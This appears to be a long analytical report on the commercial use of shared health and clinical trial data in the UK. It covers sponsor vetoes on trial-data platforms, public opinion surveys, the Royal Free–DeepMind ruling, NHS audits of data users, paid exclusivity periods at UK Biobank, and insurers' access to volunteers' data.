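None of the platforms publishes a count of commercial applicants. In *J&J Propels Data Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, an early interview in Applied Clinical Trials, a Johnson & Johnson representative said that most of the first 73 requests to YODA came from academics. Some of the requests were for comparisons of the company's products with those of other manufacturers. YODA posts every request, so a reader could count the companies that applied. Vivli's list of refusals doesn't name most applicants.

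Sponsors have rarely used the veto at CSDR, where it stopped two of 757 proposals. On Vivli's list, companies cited a conflict of interest and competitive risk in refusing some or all of the data in 15 requests. AbbVie alone made seven of the 16 individual refusals behind that count. Sponsors rejected 13 requests as commercial or litigious, and 27 because the research would compete with their own publication plans.

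The true number of refusals on competitive grounds is probably higher, because companies label similar decisions differently. When the AI company Altis Labs asked several sponsors for cancer trial data, Bayer cited competitive risk, while Astellas, AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb said the request was outside their sharing policies. Takeda also gave "out of scope" as its reason for refusing a proposal to compare its haemophilia drug Adynovate with a competitor, Nuwiq.

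### Do vetoes protect sponsors from unwelcome findings?

A sponsor with a veto could block a study that might make its drug look bad and claim the reason was competitive risk. Some of the refusals on Vivli's list are consistent with this. AbbVie cited competitive risk when it refused two studies that would have pooled trials of advanced treatments for inflammatory bowel disease. The studies' titles read like ordinary medical research, although one can't tell from a title who requested the data or why.

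Sanofi refused a request for trial data to compare enzyme replacement therapies with supportive care alone in late-onset Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder. Sanofi sells such a therapy, and the study would also have examined whether the treatments were worth their cost. The reason given on Vivli's list is that the proposal was not in the best interests of patients. But patients also have an interest in knowing how well a treatment works. If Sanofi feared that health services would use a poor result to stop paying for treatment, it could have disputed the result once it was published.

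A sponsor's public statements can obscure how much control it has over access to its data. Bayer's data statement in *Disease progression patterns and association of prostate-specific antigen level* says the company "is not involved in the decisions made by the independent review panel". That is consistent with the rules, but Bayer could refuse Altis Labs before any panel reviewed the request.

However, few researchers seem to want to check sponsors' results. Ann Marie Navar of Duke University analyzed requests to three major databases and found that few aimed to validate published findings, according to Pink Sheet's *Open Trial Databases Not Widely Popular*. Vetoes therefore cannot have blocked many formal attempts at re-analysis, although some researchers may have expected a refusal and not applied.

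Sponsors reply that without some control, rivals could use the results of trials that other companies paid for to skip early studies of their own or to get their drugs approved. Mondaq's *Transparency of pre clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* describes many drug companies as willing to disclose data for non-commercial purposes but wary of wholesale release. Kao's findings suggest that the fear is sincere, since it affects what companies publish, but they do not show that any rival has exploited shared patient records.

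EMA's terms forbid the use of its reports in marketing applications, which addresses the most direct kind of free-riding without requiring a veto. EMA accepts no responsibility for whether users comply, so sponsors must enforce the terms themselves, and they can sue under Dutch law. El Emam and Boardman (2018), in *Are Clinical Trial Data Shared by the EMA Under Policy 0070*, argued that because the terms are enforceable, the reports are not simply public data. A lawsuit is a plausible threat when a rival copies a report into an application that a regulator will read, but a much weaker one when the rival only learns from the report.

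According to CSDR's *Did Not Meet Requirements*, GSK refuses academic groups that want to train an AI model on its data unless they publish the model and code for broad non-commercial use. This condition allows the research but makes it harder for one group to keep the benefits to itself.

Sponsors also argue that trial participants may have agreed only to certain uses of their records, and that a sponsor should not release them for others. Vivli lists seven requests that failed companies' consent policies, in whole or in part. It lists more than 70 other refusals under "legal, contractual or consent provisions", a category too broad to show how often consent was the obstacle. A sponsor has good reason to refuse when the consent form rules out the proposed research. But unless the form treats companies differently, it also rules out the same project from a university. CSDR's sponsors check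 consent separately from competitive risk, so they do not need a veto on competitive grounds to protect consent.

Johnson & Johnson has shared trial data through YODA since 2014 without a veto over requests, which is the best evidence that sponsors can do so. But it is only one company, and YODA's ban on commercial projects gives it some of the protection that other sponsors get from vetoes.

### Has a rival misused shared data?

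There appears to be no public case of a manufacturer using patient-level data from YODA, CSDR or Vivli for a competing product. This is only weak evidence that sharing with rivals is safe. The platforms' rules exclude openly commercial projects, so few rivals may ever have had the data.

Misuse would also be hard to detect. YODA's secure platform prevents users from copying records, but a company that learned from them could change the dose or length of its own trial without leaving a trace. CSDR and Vivli publish figures on refusals and publications but none on breaches. They also take some of what applicants write on trust. So and Knoppers note that CSDR asks researchers whether they have ethics approval but usually does not require evidence.

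The duty to publish is one of the few conditions that outsiders can check. By spring 2024, CSDR had 129 published projects and 24 that had published nothing more than 18 months after their access closed. Neglect is the most likely explanation in most of these 24 cases. Ross told Clinical Leader that many early YODA researchers treated the data as an extra project and never finished the analysis, which led YODA to introduce annual reviews. But outsiders cannot tell from CSDR's figures whether an applicant abandoned a study or kept the results for its own use.

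## Public opinion, the DeepMind hospital deal and audits of data users, 2015 to 2022

The platforms that share trial data publish little about what applicants do with the records. NHS data holders had more evidence after care.data. Researchers asked people which commercial uses of data they would accept, and NHS auditors checked whether companies, universities and health bodies kept to their agreements. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, investigated a London hospital that had passed 1.6 million patients' records to DeepMind, Google's AI company.

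### Which commercial uses people accepted

The polling company Ipsos MORI carried out one of the most detailed British studies of the subject, *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), for the Wellcome Trust. It held 16 workshops with 246 people, including doctors and patients with long-term conditions, and then interviewed 2,017 adults across Great Britain in their homes in late 2015.

The interviewers explained that companies would not see names or addresses. For some questions, they gave each half of the sample a different version so that Ipsos MORI could compare reactions. One half heard about a drug company that wanted to check an approved drug for long-term side effects and would pay for the analysis. The other half heard about a public health regulator that wanted to do the same.

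| Use of health records | People asked | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial organisations doing health research | 2,017 | 54% | 26% |
| Regulator checking a drug for side effects | 1,020 | 54% | 14% |
| Drug company checking a drug for side effects | 997 | 53% | 19% |
| Companies marketing health products | 992 | 37% | 36% |
| Insurers developing their prices | 1,025 | 26% | 44% |

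Respondents rated the side-effect checks from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable), and the table counts 4 and 5 as in favour and 1 and 2 as against. The average score was 3.55 for the drug company and 3.65 for the regulator, and the difference was not significant. Both versions had the same purpose, so this is a fair test of whether people object to data use because the user is a drug company, and most did not. But Ipsos MORI asked only whether the use was acceptable, not whether people would believe a company that checked its own drug and reported that it was safe.

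The insurance question was about "insurance companies using health data collected in the NHS" to set prices that reflected the risk of ill health in different areas. Only 36% of those who supported commercial access for research supported this use, which is close to what the actuaries had done with hospital records. Opinion was evenly split on the marketing question, which gave the example of promoting low-fat margarine in areas with more heart disease.

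These answers fit a purpose rule, but they don't rule out an applicant rule. Nobody asked about an insurer that wanted to study the causes of stroke, so the low support could reflect dislike of insurers, the use, or both. Workshop participants wanted insurers to have no access at all because they thought insurers charged a lot and often refused to pay out, but the insurance example they discussed was also about premiums.

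Ipsos MORI found that workshop participants judged each example by asking why someone wanted the data, who they were, what kind of data it was and how they would protect it, in that order. Participants who saw no public benefit were not persuaded by good answers to the other questions. Those who saw a benefit and trusted the organisation to deliver it all accepted commercial access in principle.

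### How the wording changes the answer

Half the survey respondents had to choose between keeping companies out, even if the research did not happen, and letting companies do the research if it might lead to new treatments. Of these, 61% chose the research and 25% chose to keep companies out. Even among people who had earlier opposed commercial access, 44% chose the research. But an access committee rarely faces such a stark choice, because a university might be able to do the same study or the company might accept stricter conditions.

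The other half heard about data analysis companies that study hospital records to help the NHS improve its services. Of this group, 54% wanted the NHS to ask patients' permission first, even if some research did not happen as a result, and 34% preferred the research to go ahead. The first question offered new treatments and the second offered better services, so it would be misleading to quote the first result as support for commercial access or the second as opposition to it without mentioning this difference.

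Ipsos MORI also tested whether safeguards made a difference. When no safeguard was mentioned, 49% agreed with sharing data. Agreement was between 56% and 64% among groups told about an opt-out, anonymity, controlled access or heavy penalties, with no significant difference between the four. People evidently like to know that some protection exists. A data holder can't judge from these results which protection works, and respondents had no way of knowing that either. Across the whole sample, 17% would not let companies have the data for research under any circumstances.

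In later polls, support also varied with the wording of the question. According to Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that studies public attitudes to health data, 94% of people would share their data for NHS research, 85% for academic research and 68% for research by drug or medical technology companies. In a May 2026 poll of 1,279 UK adults, where the only purpose given was the general one of making better use of patient data, 46% supported the NHS working with universities (Understanding Patient Data, 2026), 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. Support for universities therefore exceeded support for drug companies by 17 points on the first question and 4 points on the second.

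The May poll does not prove that support has fallen since 2015, because Ipsos MORI asked specifically about health research. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* gives better evidence of a recent fall. It reports that support for working with drug companies was 48% in the previous round, only a few months earlier.

Pulse Today's *Over half of UK public do not trust international tech companies* reports a YouGov survey in which 57% of 2,081 people thought multinational technology companies could not handle patient data confidentially. Sensyne Health, which commissioned the survey, was a health technology business and may have had something to gain from distrust of larger competitors.

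### Why people change their minds after discussion

In 2015 only 16% of people said they had heard a great deal or a fair amount about how companies used health data. Some workshop participants were shocked to learn that private companies had any role in healthcare. People who know this little can only answer questions on the subject from a general feeling about companies, and a few hours of explanation may change their answers a good deal.

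The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the confidentiality of health records in England, worked with Understanding Patient Data to commission workshops on what people would count as a public benefit. The workshops were for more than 100 people from Great Yarmouth, Stockport, Plymouth and Reading. Hopkins Van Mil's *Putting Good into Practice* (2021) describes how their views on profit developed. At first some thought that profit always threatened public benefit. Others saw it as a risk that needed scrutiny, or as a normal part of healthcare.

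Some of the participants most hostile to profit softened during the workshops, as they discussed how companies pay for new treatments and what the NHS might get in return for its data, such as cheaper medicines or a share of the profits. Most participants still insisted that public benefit must outweigh profit. One from Great Yarmouth worried that a company might find several solutions in the data and choose the most profitable. An access committee would have trouble spotting this conflict of interest because it arises after approval.

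NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care ran a larger exercise in 2024. About 100 people spent 15 hours over three days in workshops in Sheffield, Plymouth, Canterbury and north London, and 4,000 others completed a ten-minute survey. According to NHS England's *Cohort 1* (2025), most workshop participants became more confident about how the health system used data. They broadly supported charging researchers more than the cost of providing the data, as long as the surplus went back to the NHS. Around a third of the survey respondents, who had received only basic information, thought it was wrong for the NHS to make money this way.

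This difference may have arisen because participants had more information, or because the organisers chose that information. NHS England wants researchers to use its data, and participants heard from researchers and patients who could describe the benefits. NHS England lists the care it put into the workshops as one reason confidence rose. To separate the effect of learning more from the effect of hearing a favourable account, the organisers would have needed a similar group that spent as long with critics.

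NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) notes that the fear of unscrupulous behaviour driven by money still influenced participants' views at the end of the discussions. In separate sessions with 88 people from groups that research often misses, some participants were more cautious. Transgender people and migrants described having had their data used against them.

A data holder can use workshops like these to learn which arrangements people might accept once they understand them, but it can't treat the results as public consent, because almost none of the people whose records it holds have had the 15 hours of explanation. When a newspaper reports a deal with a company, those patients will react based on what they already know.

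### The 2021 GP data plan

In 2021 the NHS tried again to collect GP records from across England, through a programme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. Understanding Patient Data reports that more than 1.3 million people registered a national opt-out in one month, and the opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. By June 2026 it was 5.7%. Computer Weekly writes that the programme almost collapsed because people knew too little about the benefits of sharing data for research.

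An opt-out is stronger evidence of concern than a survey answer, because registering one takes effort. But it is poor evidence of concern about companies, because patients could not use the national opt-out to refuse companies alone. An objection to drug companies, distrust of the government and fear of hackers all looked the same in the figures. Understanding Patient Data also found that 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out.

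People's own reports of opting out are even less reliable. In the May 2026 poll, 27% thought they had opted out, nearly five times the official rate. The official figure covers only England and one way of opting out, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

News coverage of UK Biobank that spring described participants' data being offered for sale. Among people who remembered stories about UK Biobank, 43% said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data and 24% said they had not. Understanding Patient Data sees this as a sign that many people still valued the research. It seems more likely that respondents were expressing general approval of medical research than that news of the breach had increased it.

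### When a project serves both profit and the public

HSCIC became NHS Digital in 2016, and NHS England absorbed it in 2023. Throughout, the Care Act's purpose rule barred releases for solely commercial uses, but few applicants would describe their purpose that way. Reviewers have a harder time judging projects that might benefit both the company and patients.

The National Data Guardian's *What do we mean by public benefit?* (2022) drew on the 2021 workshops to give reviewers a method for assessing public benefit. It applies when an organisation uses or releases care data for purposes other than care without patients' consent. If a company's profit is the only benefit, the use does not qualify. If there are other benefits, reviewers consider whether the company's gain will also improve the health system for patients, whether the NHS is getting fair terms, and whether the company will share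 its findings. The applicant has to explain openly how its commercial interests are proportionate to the public benefit.

Reviewers then consider whether the use could threaten privacy, worsen inequality, discourage patients from seeking care or damage trust in data sharing. They also look for a less risky way of doing the same work.

The guidance gives the invented example of a company that has designed an algorithm to sort hospital patients by risk and suggest treatment. The company wants five years of de-identified records on 15 million inpatients to test the algorithm, and plans to sell the finished tool to NHS hospitals.

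The panel finds that the tool could help patients and that the company would not be the only one to benefit. It seeks reassurance that the NHS would pay a fair price, and asks why fully anonymous data would not be enough. Nobody yet knows whether the tool works or what it would cost, so the panel cannot settle the matter at the start. It approves the project subject to regular reviews, publishes its reasons, and will end the company's access if the benefit does not appear.

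This is sensible, but by the time a review goes badly, the company may have learned what it needed from the records, and ending access will not take that knowledge away. "Proportionate" also has no set figure. Some of the 2021 participants suggested companies should declare their expected profits in advance, and others replied that most companies could not predict them.

The method deals better with a study like the actuaries' than a bar on solely commercial purposes would, because an applicant could get past the bar by adding a public health report. Reviewers who followed the Guardian's guidance would also have to consider whether higher premiums in poorer areas would worsen inequality, and could refuse the application on that ground.

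NHS Digital had its own standards and took advice from the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data, whose members included lay people. The group's chair, Kirsty Irvine, welcomed the National Data Guardian's *NDG guidance enabling better public benefit evaluations* as a "helpful steer" for complex commercial cases. Her support suggests that reviewers found the method workable, but judging how strictly they applied it would require comparing approved and refused applications.

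### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

Hospitals can also make their own agreements with companies. On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free, an NHS trust that manages a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of DeepMind. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* reports that the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial patient records, which contained identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years.

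DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to detect acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and alert staff. The hospital provided the records for clinical safety tests of the app. Nobody seriously disputed that detecting kidney injury faster would help patients, so the project had a much clearer public benefit than the actuaries' study.

The hospital treated the transfer as part of patients' direct care, for which NHS staff can normally assume that patients agree to their records being shared. The National Data Guardian's guidance defines direct care as work to prevent, investigate or treat illness in individuals, including checks on the quality of that work by professionals who have a legitimate relationship with the patient. An alert about a patient whose kidneys are failing fits that definition well, but a test of a new app on five years of patients' records does not, because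 many of those patients had gone home long before and had no kidney problem.

In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Its statement *Royal Free* (2017) found that the hospital had not adequately informed patients that the test would use their data. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) adds that the shortcomings broke at least four of the Act's data protection principles.

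The hospital signed an undertaking that, according to the ICO, required it to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials and to explain how it would respect its duty of confidence to patients. It also had to assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit, which the Commissioner could publish. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) notes that the undertaking also covered the stricter data protection law that had come into force in 2018.

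The ICO imposed no fine. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the ICO would have had to show that the failures were likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and the law firm doubted that it could. The undertaking allowed Streams to go on using the data. The ICO ruled against only the hospital, because the hospital was legally responsible for the records. A company in DeepMind's position could therefore conclude that it may keep its project even if a hospital breaks the law by sharing too much data.

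A ban on companies would have prevented the transfer, but a university that tested the same app on the same records, with as little notice to patients, would have had the same legal problem. Better remedies would have been to tell patients, test on fewer records, and let someone outside the hospital decide on access. The Royal Free had its own conflict of interest, because it wanted the app to work and was also deciding whether the developer could have the data.

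The case shows that a useful purpose does not make a transfer lawful, and that a data holder can be the one at fault. It became public because it involved Google and attracted press attention. A single case cannot show how often hospitals make similar agreements with less famous companies or with universities.

### What the audits found

Audits cover many more organisations. Partridge recommended them in 2014, and NHS Digital later published reports on individual recipients. In 2022, for example, its auditors examined Genomics England in March and University College London in September. They checked each organisation's practices against a general contract and an agreement covering the particular data. They did both audits remotely, and held the University College London interviews over six days. Such audits can uncover poor records or missing controls, but are less likely to uncover a use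 of data that staff want to hide.

The BMJ, a medical journal, analysed the audits in May 2022, and its reporter Esther Oxford found that hundreds of organisations had breached their data-sharing agreements in the previous seven years. The organisations included drug companies, universities and the NHS bodies that commission local care, according to Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022). The drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Imperial College London were among those with "high risk" breaches, meaning they were handling data outside the agreed terms and might not be protecting confidentiality.

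In another high-risk case, local NHS commissioners gave sensitive data that identified patients to Virgin Care, a private healthcare provider, without NHS Digital's permission. This breach would be hard to classify in a comparison of companies and public bodies, because the commissioners released the data and the company received it. Genomics England is hard to classify for a different reason, since it is legally a company but the government owns it.

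None of the organisations had lost access to patient data, according to the IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patients' high-risk data, says BMJ*. Desai and colleagues had reported that researchers fear losing access far more than prosecution, which would mean NHS Digital was not using its most effective penalty.

According to its *Data sharing audits*, NHS England can suspend an organisation's access, order it to destroy the data, or report it to the ICO, but it weighs any penalty against the possible harm to patient care. Such harm is a good reason not to cut off a hospital that needs the data to treat people, but a much weaker reason to spare a drug company or a university department whose research could wait until it had fixed the problem.

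The BMJ's findings are good evidence that breaches were common among both companies and universities, but they don't show which group behaved worse. A fair comparison would need the number of audits of each group, because a group with more audits will tend to have more recorded breaches. It would also have to account for how NHS Digital chose which organisations to audit. If it concentrated on those that held the most sensitive records or had caused concern before, the breach rate among audited organisations would be higher than the rate among all recipients.

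The comparison would also have to separate breaches by seriousness and motive. A university that keeps records on a server its agreement doesn't list and a company that uses records to price a product it never mentioned have both broken the rules. But only the company has gained from using data for a purpose the access committee did not approve, and an auditor who mainly checks security and paperwork is more likely to notice the university's breach.

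## Drug companies that pay for data at UK Biobank, 2017 to 2026

UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told peers in April 2026 that companies had invested about £250 million in it, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). Companies that paid for new data could usually work on it for several months before other researchers could.

The Medical Research Council and the charity Wellcome set up UK Biobank in 2003. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 from across Britain. The volunteers answered questions about their health and habits, gave blood, urine and saliva, and agreed to let UK Biobank follow their medical records for years afterwards.

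Researchers have been able to apply for the data since 2012. Universities and companies go through the same process, sign the same contract and pay fees that cover UK Biobank's costs. They must publish their findings and return their results for others to use. Conroy, Sellors and colleagues (2019) reported in *The advantages of UK Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research* that 12% of registered researchers worked in industry and that UK Biobank approved 99% of applications for data alone.

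### How the exclusivity period works

A frozen blood sample is of little use until someone pays a laboratory to measure the genes or proteins in it. Each measurement uses up some of the sample, so UK Biobank prefers to test all the volunteers' samples at once and share the results. Testing on this scale is very expensive, and UK Biobank offers those who pay for it an exclusivity period, during which they can use the data before other researchers can.

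UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011) promised access "without preferential or exclusive access for any person", but let researchers who funded new measurements use them first for a "limited period". The 2022 version set this period at nine months, under the heading "No preferential or exclusive access".

The laboratory measures the samples and sends the results to UK Biobank, which checks their quality. UK Biobank then releases a code that links each result to the same volunteer's illnesses, scans and other records. The nine months start then, and when they end UK Biobank opens the new data to all approved researchers. Results from large projects arrive in batches, each with its own nine months. This order protects other researchers, because a company must hand over the results before it can connect them to anyone's health.

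### What the companies paid for

| Data | Who paid | Amount | Head start | Open to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exomes of over 470,000 people | Regeneron, GSK and seven other drug companies | $10m from each of the seven | about nine months | March 2019 to July 2022 |
| Whole genomes of 450,000 people | four drug companies, a public funder and Wellcome | £200m, half from the companies | nine months, twice | November 2021 to November 2023 |
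| Nearly 3,000 proteins in 54,000 people | 13 drug companies | not given | nine months under the standard rule | late 2023 |
| Up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples | 14 companies, later also the government | not given | nine months | still under way in April 2026 |
| Immune profiles from 80,000 samples | three technology companies, with a government grant | grant of £1.57m | none announced | "over time" |

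The exome is the 1 to 2% of a person's DNA that contains the instructions for making proteins. Regeneron and GSK agreed in March 2017 to sequence the exomes of the first 50,000 volunteers. The following January, Regeneron (2018) announced that AbbVie, Alnylam, AstraZeneca, Biogen and Pfizer would each pay $10 million towards sequencing the rest. According to Pfizer, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda later joined on the same terms. Regeneron did the sequencing itself. Fox Business' *Rivals Help Fund Regeneron's Gene-Sequencing Effort* reported an exclusivity period of six to 12 months, but UK Biobank later said the nine-month period in its genome deal mirrored the exome arrangement.

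UK Biobank said the companies' money would make the exome data available in 2019 instead of 2022. Regeneron promised only that sequencing would finish in 2019 and that all researchers would have the data by the end of 2020. UK Biobank released the first 50,000 exomes in March 2019 and the last batch in July 2022. Researchers got many of the exomes sooner than they would have without the money, but the full dataset came nowhere near three years early.

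Whole-genome sequencing also covers the 98% or so of DNA outside the exome. The Medical Research Council paid for a pilot on 50,000 volunteers. Wellcome and the government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), each gave £50 million to sequence the other 450,000, and Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson gave £100 million between them. Amgen owns deCODE Genetics, one of the two laboratories that did the sequencing.

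According to UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*, the exclusive access went to the consortium's industry members. This deal is the hardest of them all to defend, because taxpayers and a charity had paid half the cost, yet university researchers had to wait for all of the data.

The genome files were too large to download, so UK Biobank built its secure platform to hold them. The four companies started using the platform in late 2020, and it opened to everyone else in September 2021. UK Biobank had planned to give the companies the first genomes at the end of May 2020, so other researchers should have had them nine months later, by about the end of February 2021. Those researchers got the first 200,000 in November 2021. If the companies began their analysis when they joined the platform, their head start was closer to a year than to nine months.

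Levels of proteins in the blood reflect a person's habits and illnesses as well as their genes. In the first protein project, according to UK Biobank, ten companies agreed to measure almost 1,500 proteins in about 53,000 volunteers. The number of proteins had roughly doubled by the time the project published its results. The second project began in January 2025. Dan N of UK Biobank's communications team wrote in *World’s largest population proteomics study underway* that it aimed to measure up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples, including second samples that 100,000 volunteers gave up to 15 years after their first. SCI's *UK Biobank* reports that the 14 companies agreed to pay for only the first 300,000 samples and that UK Biobank was looking for more money. Collins told peers that the government was now helping to pay for the rest of the volunteers.

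In a separate protein project, Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, agreed with deCODE and Standard BioTools to pay for 30,000 samples and let UK Biobank share the results with everyone as soon as they passed quality checks. The results from a further 20,000 samples were to go first to a group that included deCODE, GSK and Johnson & Johnson. Illumina has little reason to keep results secret because it gains when many researchers see what its products can do, whereas a drug company gains from noticing something its competitors have missed. Data holders may therefore be able to avoid exclusivity periods by looking for funders that sell equipment.

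pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank partners with industry on 'most detailed' immune map* (2026) describes the newest project, a plan by IMU Biosciences, Waters and Ultima Genomics to produce more than 100 million data points on the immune system from each of 80,000 blood samples. The partners hope to extend this to all 500,000 volunteers. They have announced no exclusivity period, although UK Biobank's rules would let them request one. Other researchers' access will also depend on the platform, which UK Biobank closed after the data breach of April 2026 and planned to reopen in phases from September.

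### What nine months is worth

Some genetic variants raise or lower the amount of a particular protein in the blood. Medical Xpress (2023) reported in October that the first protein project had found over 14,000 such links, more than 80% of them new. Researchers elsewhere would get the data "in the coming weeks". The companies had found and written up the most obvious results before a university team could use the data.

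Suppose one of these links shows that people with a certain variant have unusually little of some protein, and those people have also had unusually few heart attacks, according to their medical records. That would suggest a drug that lowers the protein might prevent heart attacks in other people. A company that spots this early can start work on the drug and apply for a patent, which normally goes to whoever applies first. A small biotechnology company outside the consortium might find the same link nine months later and be too late to get the patent.

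This case is hypothetical, and it is hard to tell how often anything like it has happened. Collins counted almost 1,000 patents based on UK Biobank data but did not say how many came from work done during an exclusivity period. UK Biobank makes no claim to researchers' inventions. If a patent holder unreasonably restricts health research, UK Biobank can demand a licence that lets other approved researchers use the invention in their own projects, but by 2022 it had never needed to.

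Each exome partner paid $10 million, which gives a rough idea of what the head start was worth, since a company willing to wait could have had the same data for an ordinary access fee. However, the partners were also paying for the data to exist sooner, so the head start alone was probably worth less than $10 million to some of them. It gave them an advantage over universities and smaller companies that could not afford to join, but not over one another, because all the partners got the data at the same time.

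A nine-month head start is also short compared with the decade or more it usually takes to develop a drug, and Regeneron said about 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials. The head start therefore matters most for patents and first publications, and has much less effect on which company eventually sells a treatment.

### Equal access and paid priority

The main argument for exclusivity periods is that the data might not exist without them. If everyone got the data at the same time, each company would do best to let its competitors pay and then apply for access. Conroy and colleagues, who worked at UK Biobank, argued that most public funders could not make investments this large. This is convincing for the exomes and the first protein project, which companies paid for, but less so for the genomes, because UKRI and Wellcome paid £100 million and the Medical Research Council had already paid for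 the pilot. The government could have paid the other half, though that would have left £100 million less for other research.

Other researchers have benefited. When UK Biobank announced the genome deal later in 2019, more than 100 projects around the world were already using the exomes it had released that March. UK Biobank expects to run for decades, so a nine-month delay does very little harm to science.

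The objection is that UK Biobank promised something different. Conroy and colleagues write that volunteers agreed to let companies use the data "on the same basis as academic researchers", and a company that gets the data first is not obviously on the same basis. The Sanger Institute, the other laboratory that sequenced the genomes, says in *500,000 whole human genomes will be a game-changer* that industry partners would have "preferential access", which is exactly what the heading in UK Biobank's rules prohibits. BioPharma Dive reported that the four companies would pay about $120 million "for exclusive access".

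A university that pays for new measurements may request the same nine months, so UK Biobank can reply that its rule treats everyone alike. But few universities have $10 million to spend on this. The new measurements are also valuable largely because UK Biobank can link them to medical records and questionnaires. The volunteers provided that data for free, and taxpayers and charities mostly paid to collect it.

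On balance the arrangement seems reasonable, because the delay is short and the data are open afterwards. But the companies are paying for priority, and UK Biobank should drop the heading in which it denies this.

Some peers were more concerned about money. Lord Drayson asked Collins whether Britain could go on "providing economic value for free to other countries" when taxpayers had provided most of UK Biobank's funding. Collins replied that UK Biobank increases the total economic value, so Britain gains even if other countries do too. Companies compensate UK Biobank with data, which is simpler than negotiating a share of future profits and benefits researchers even if no drug succeeds. But if one does, taxpayers get no share of the sales.

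### Depending on the companies that use the data

Conroy and colleagues wrote in 2019 that industry was "effectively becoming a funder of UK Biobank". A data holder that relies on some of its users for money may find it hard to refuse them. It might agree to a longer exclusivity period, choose measurements that suit drug companies, or be lenient with a funder that breaks its contract.

There is no sign that the exclusivity period has grown. It was nine months in 2019, and UK Biobank announced the same period for the protein project in 2025. Because the period is fixed and published, a company can't bargain for a longer one without other researchers noticing. Companies also seem to have little formal power over UK Biobank. UK Biobank says the key funders represented on its board are Wellcome, two public research funders and two medical charities.

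It is harder to know whether companies influence what UK Biobank measures. Protein levels are useful to academics as well as drug companies, and nobody knows which measurements UK Biobank would have chosen with only public money. There also appears to be no public case of a funder breaking its contract, so outsiders cannot judge how UK Biobank would respond to a breach.

UK Biobank's dependence on outside funders is likely to grow. Collins told peers that a new facility in Manchester would attract more investment from abroad, so that outside funders would pay for "a much bigger proportion of the resource". UK Biobank's board approved the genome deal and is also responsible for making sure the organisation can pay its bills. It would be safer for people with no responsibility for raising money to decide whether a funder gets an exclusivity period.

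### Why insurers caused a bigger dispute

The drug company deals have attracted much less criticism than insurers' use of UK Biobank data. Volunteers joined to help research into the causes and treatment of disease, and drug companies mostly want the data for that purpose. An insurer might use the same data to charge people like the volunteers more. The Ipsos MORI survey found much more support for drug companies using data for safety checks than for insurers using it to set prices. But those questions did not cover companies paying to use data before other researchers, and many volunteers may not know that this is possible.

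UK Biobank and the companies also announced the deals themselves, naming the funders and usually giving the length of the head start, so newspapers had less to expose. Researchers who have to wait lose the most. But they eventually get the data, often want the next dataset too, and need UK Biobank's approval for future projects, so they have reasons not to complain loudly.

Withdrawals by volunteers are a poor guide to the difference, because UK Biobank gave no figure for the drug company deals. Even after press coverage of insurers, it recorded only 31 withdrawals, fewer than one volunteer in 10,000. It recorded 166 after coverage of its use by researchers in China.

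## Insurers and an embryo-screening company at UK Biobank, 2002 to 2024

In November 2023 the Observer, a British newspaper, reported that UK Biobank had given volunteers' data to companies that build tools for insurers. UK Biobank had once promised that insurers would not get its data, even in anonymised form. A year later the Guardian reported that Heliospect, an American company, had used UK Biobank data to develop genetic risk scores and was exploring their use in screening embryos. Volunteers had agreed to health-related research in the public interest, and both disputes were about what counts as such research.

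### What UK Biobank told the public

When UK Biobank announced its plans in 2002, some people feared that insurers would use the data to refuse cover to anyone with particular genes. UK Biobank responded with a promise on its website. Most of the wording in this table comes from Das's Observer investigation, *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*.

| Text | Date | What it meant for insurers and other companies |
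|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers on the website | until February 2006 | No individual results for insurers, "nor will they be allowed access to anonymised data" |
| Leaflets and consent forms for volunteers | 2006 to 2010 | Private firms could use anonymised data for "health-related" research, with no mention of insurers |
| Access rules | 2011 | Companies and universities would face the same process and criteria |
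| Website guidance on tobacco, since removed | in or before 2014 | It was "virtually impossible" to see a tobacco company's application succeeding |

UK Biobank told the Observer that the promise no longer applied because it was made before recruitment formally began, and volunteers were given revised information when they enrolled. The dates support this. But according to Das, the revised leaflets and forms did not correct the earlier promise, so someone who read the website in 2005 and joined in 2007 would have had to notice that the promise was missing to know that it had changed.

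Nobody knows how many volunteers had seen the promise. It also mattered to people who never joined, because it was on the website while the public and Parliament debated whether the project was acceptable.

UK Biobank had also given an assurance that insurers would "not be given any individual's information, samples or test results". It now says this meant information linked to a person's name or other identity. That reading is possible, but a de-identified record still describes one individual's illnesses and habits. Few volunteers would have guessed that the assurance did not cover such records.

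UK Biobank's tobacco guidance is a useful comparison. Metcalf and Sadowski's *Asserting the public interest in health data* reproduces it from a 2014 article by Capps and van der Eijk. UK Biobank explained that applicants had to be genuine health researchers working for the public good, and that a tobacco company was very unlikely to meet this test. It took the same view of researchers funded directly or indirectly by the industry. The rule was formally about the applicant's purpose, but it worked almost like a rule about who could apply, because UK Biobank predicted the result from the applicant's identity.

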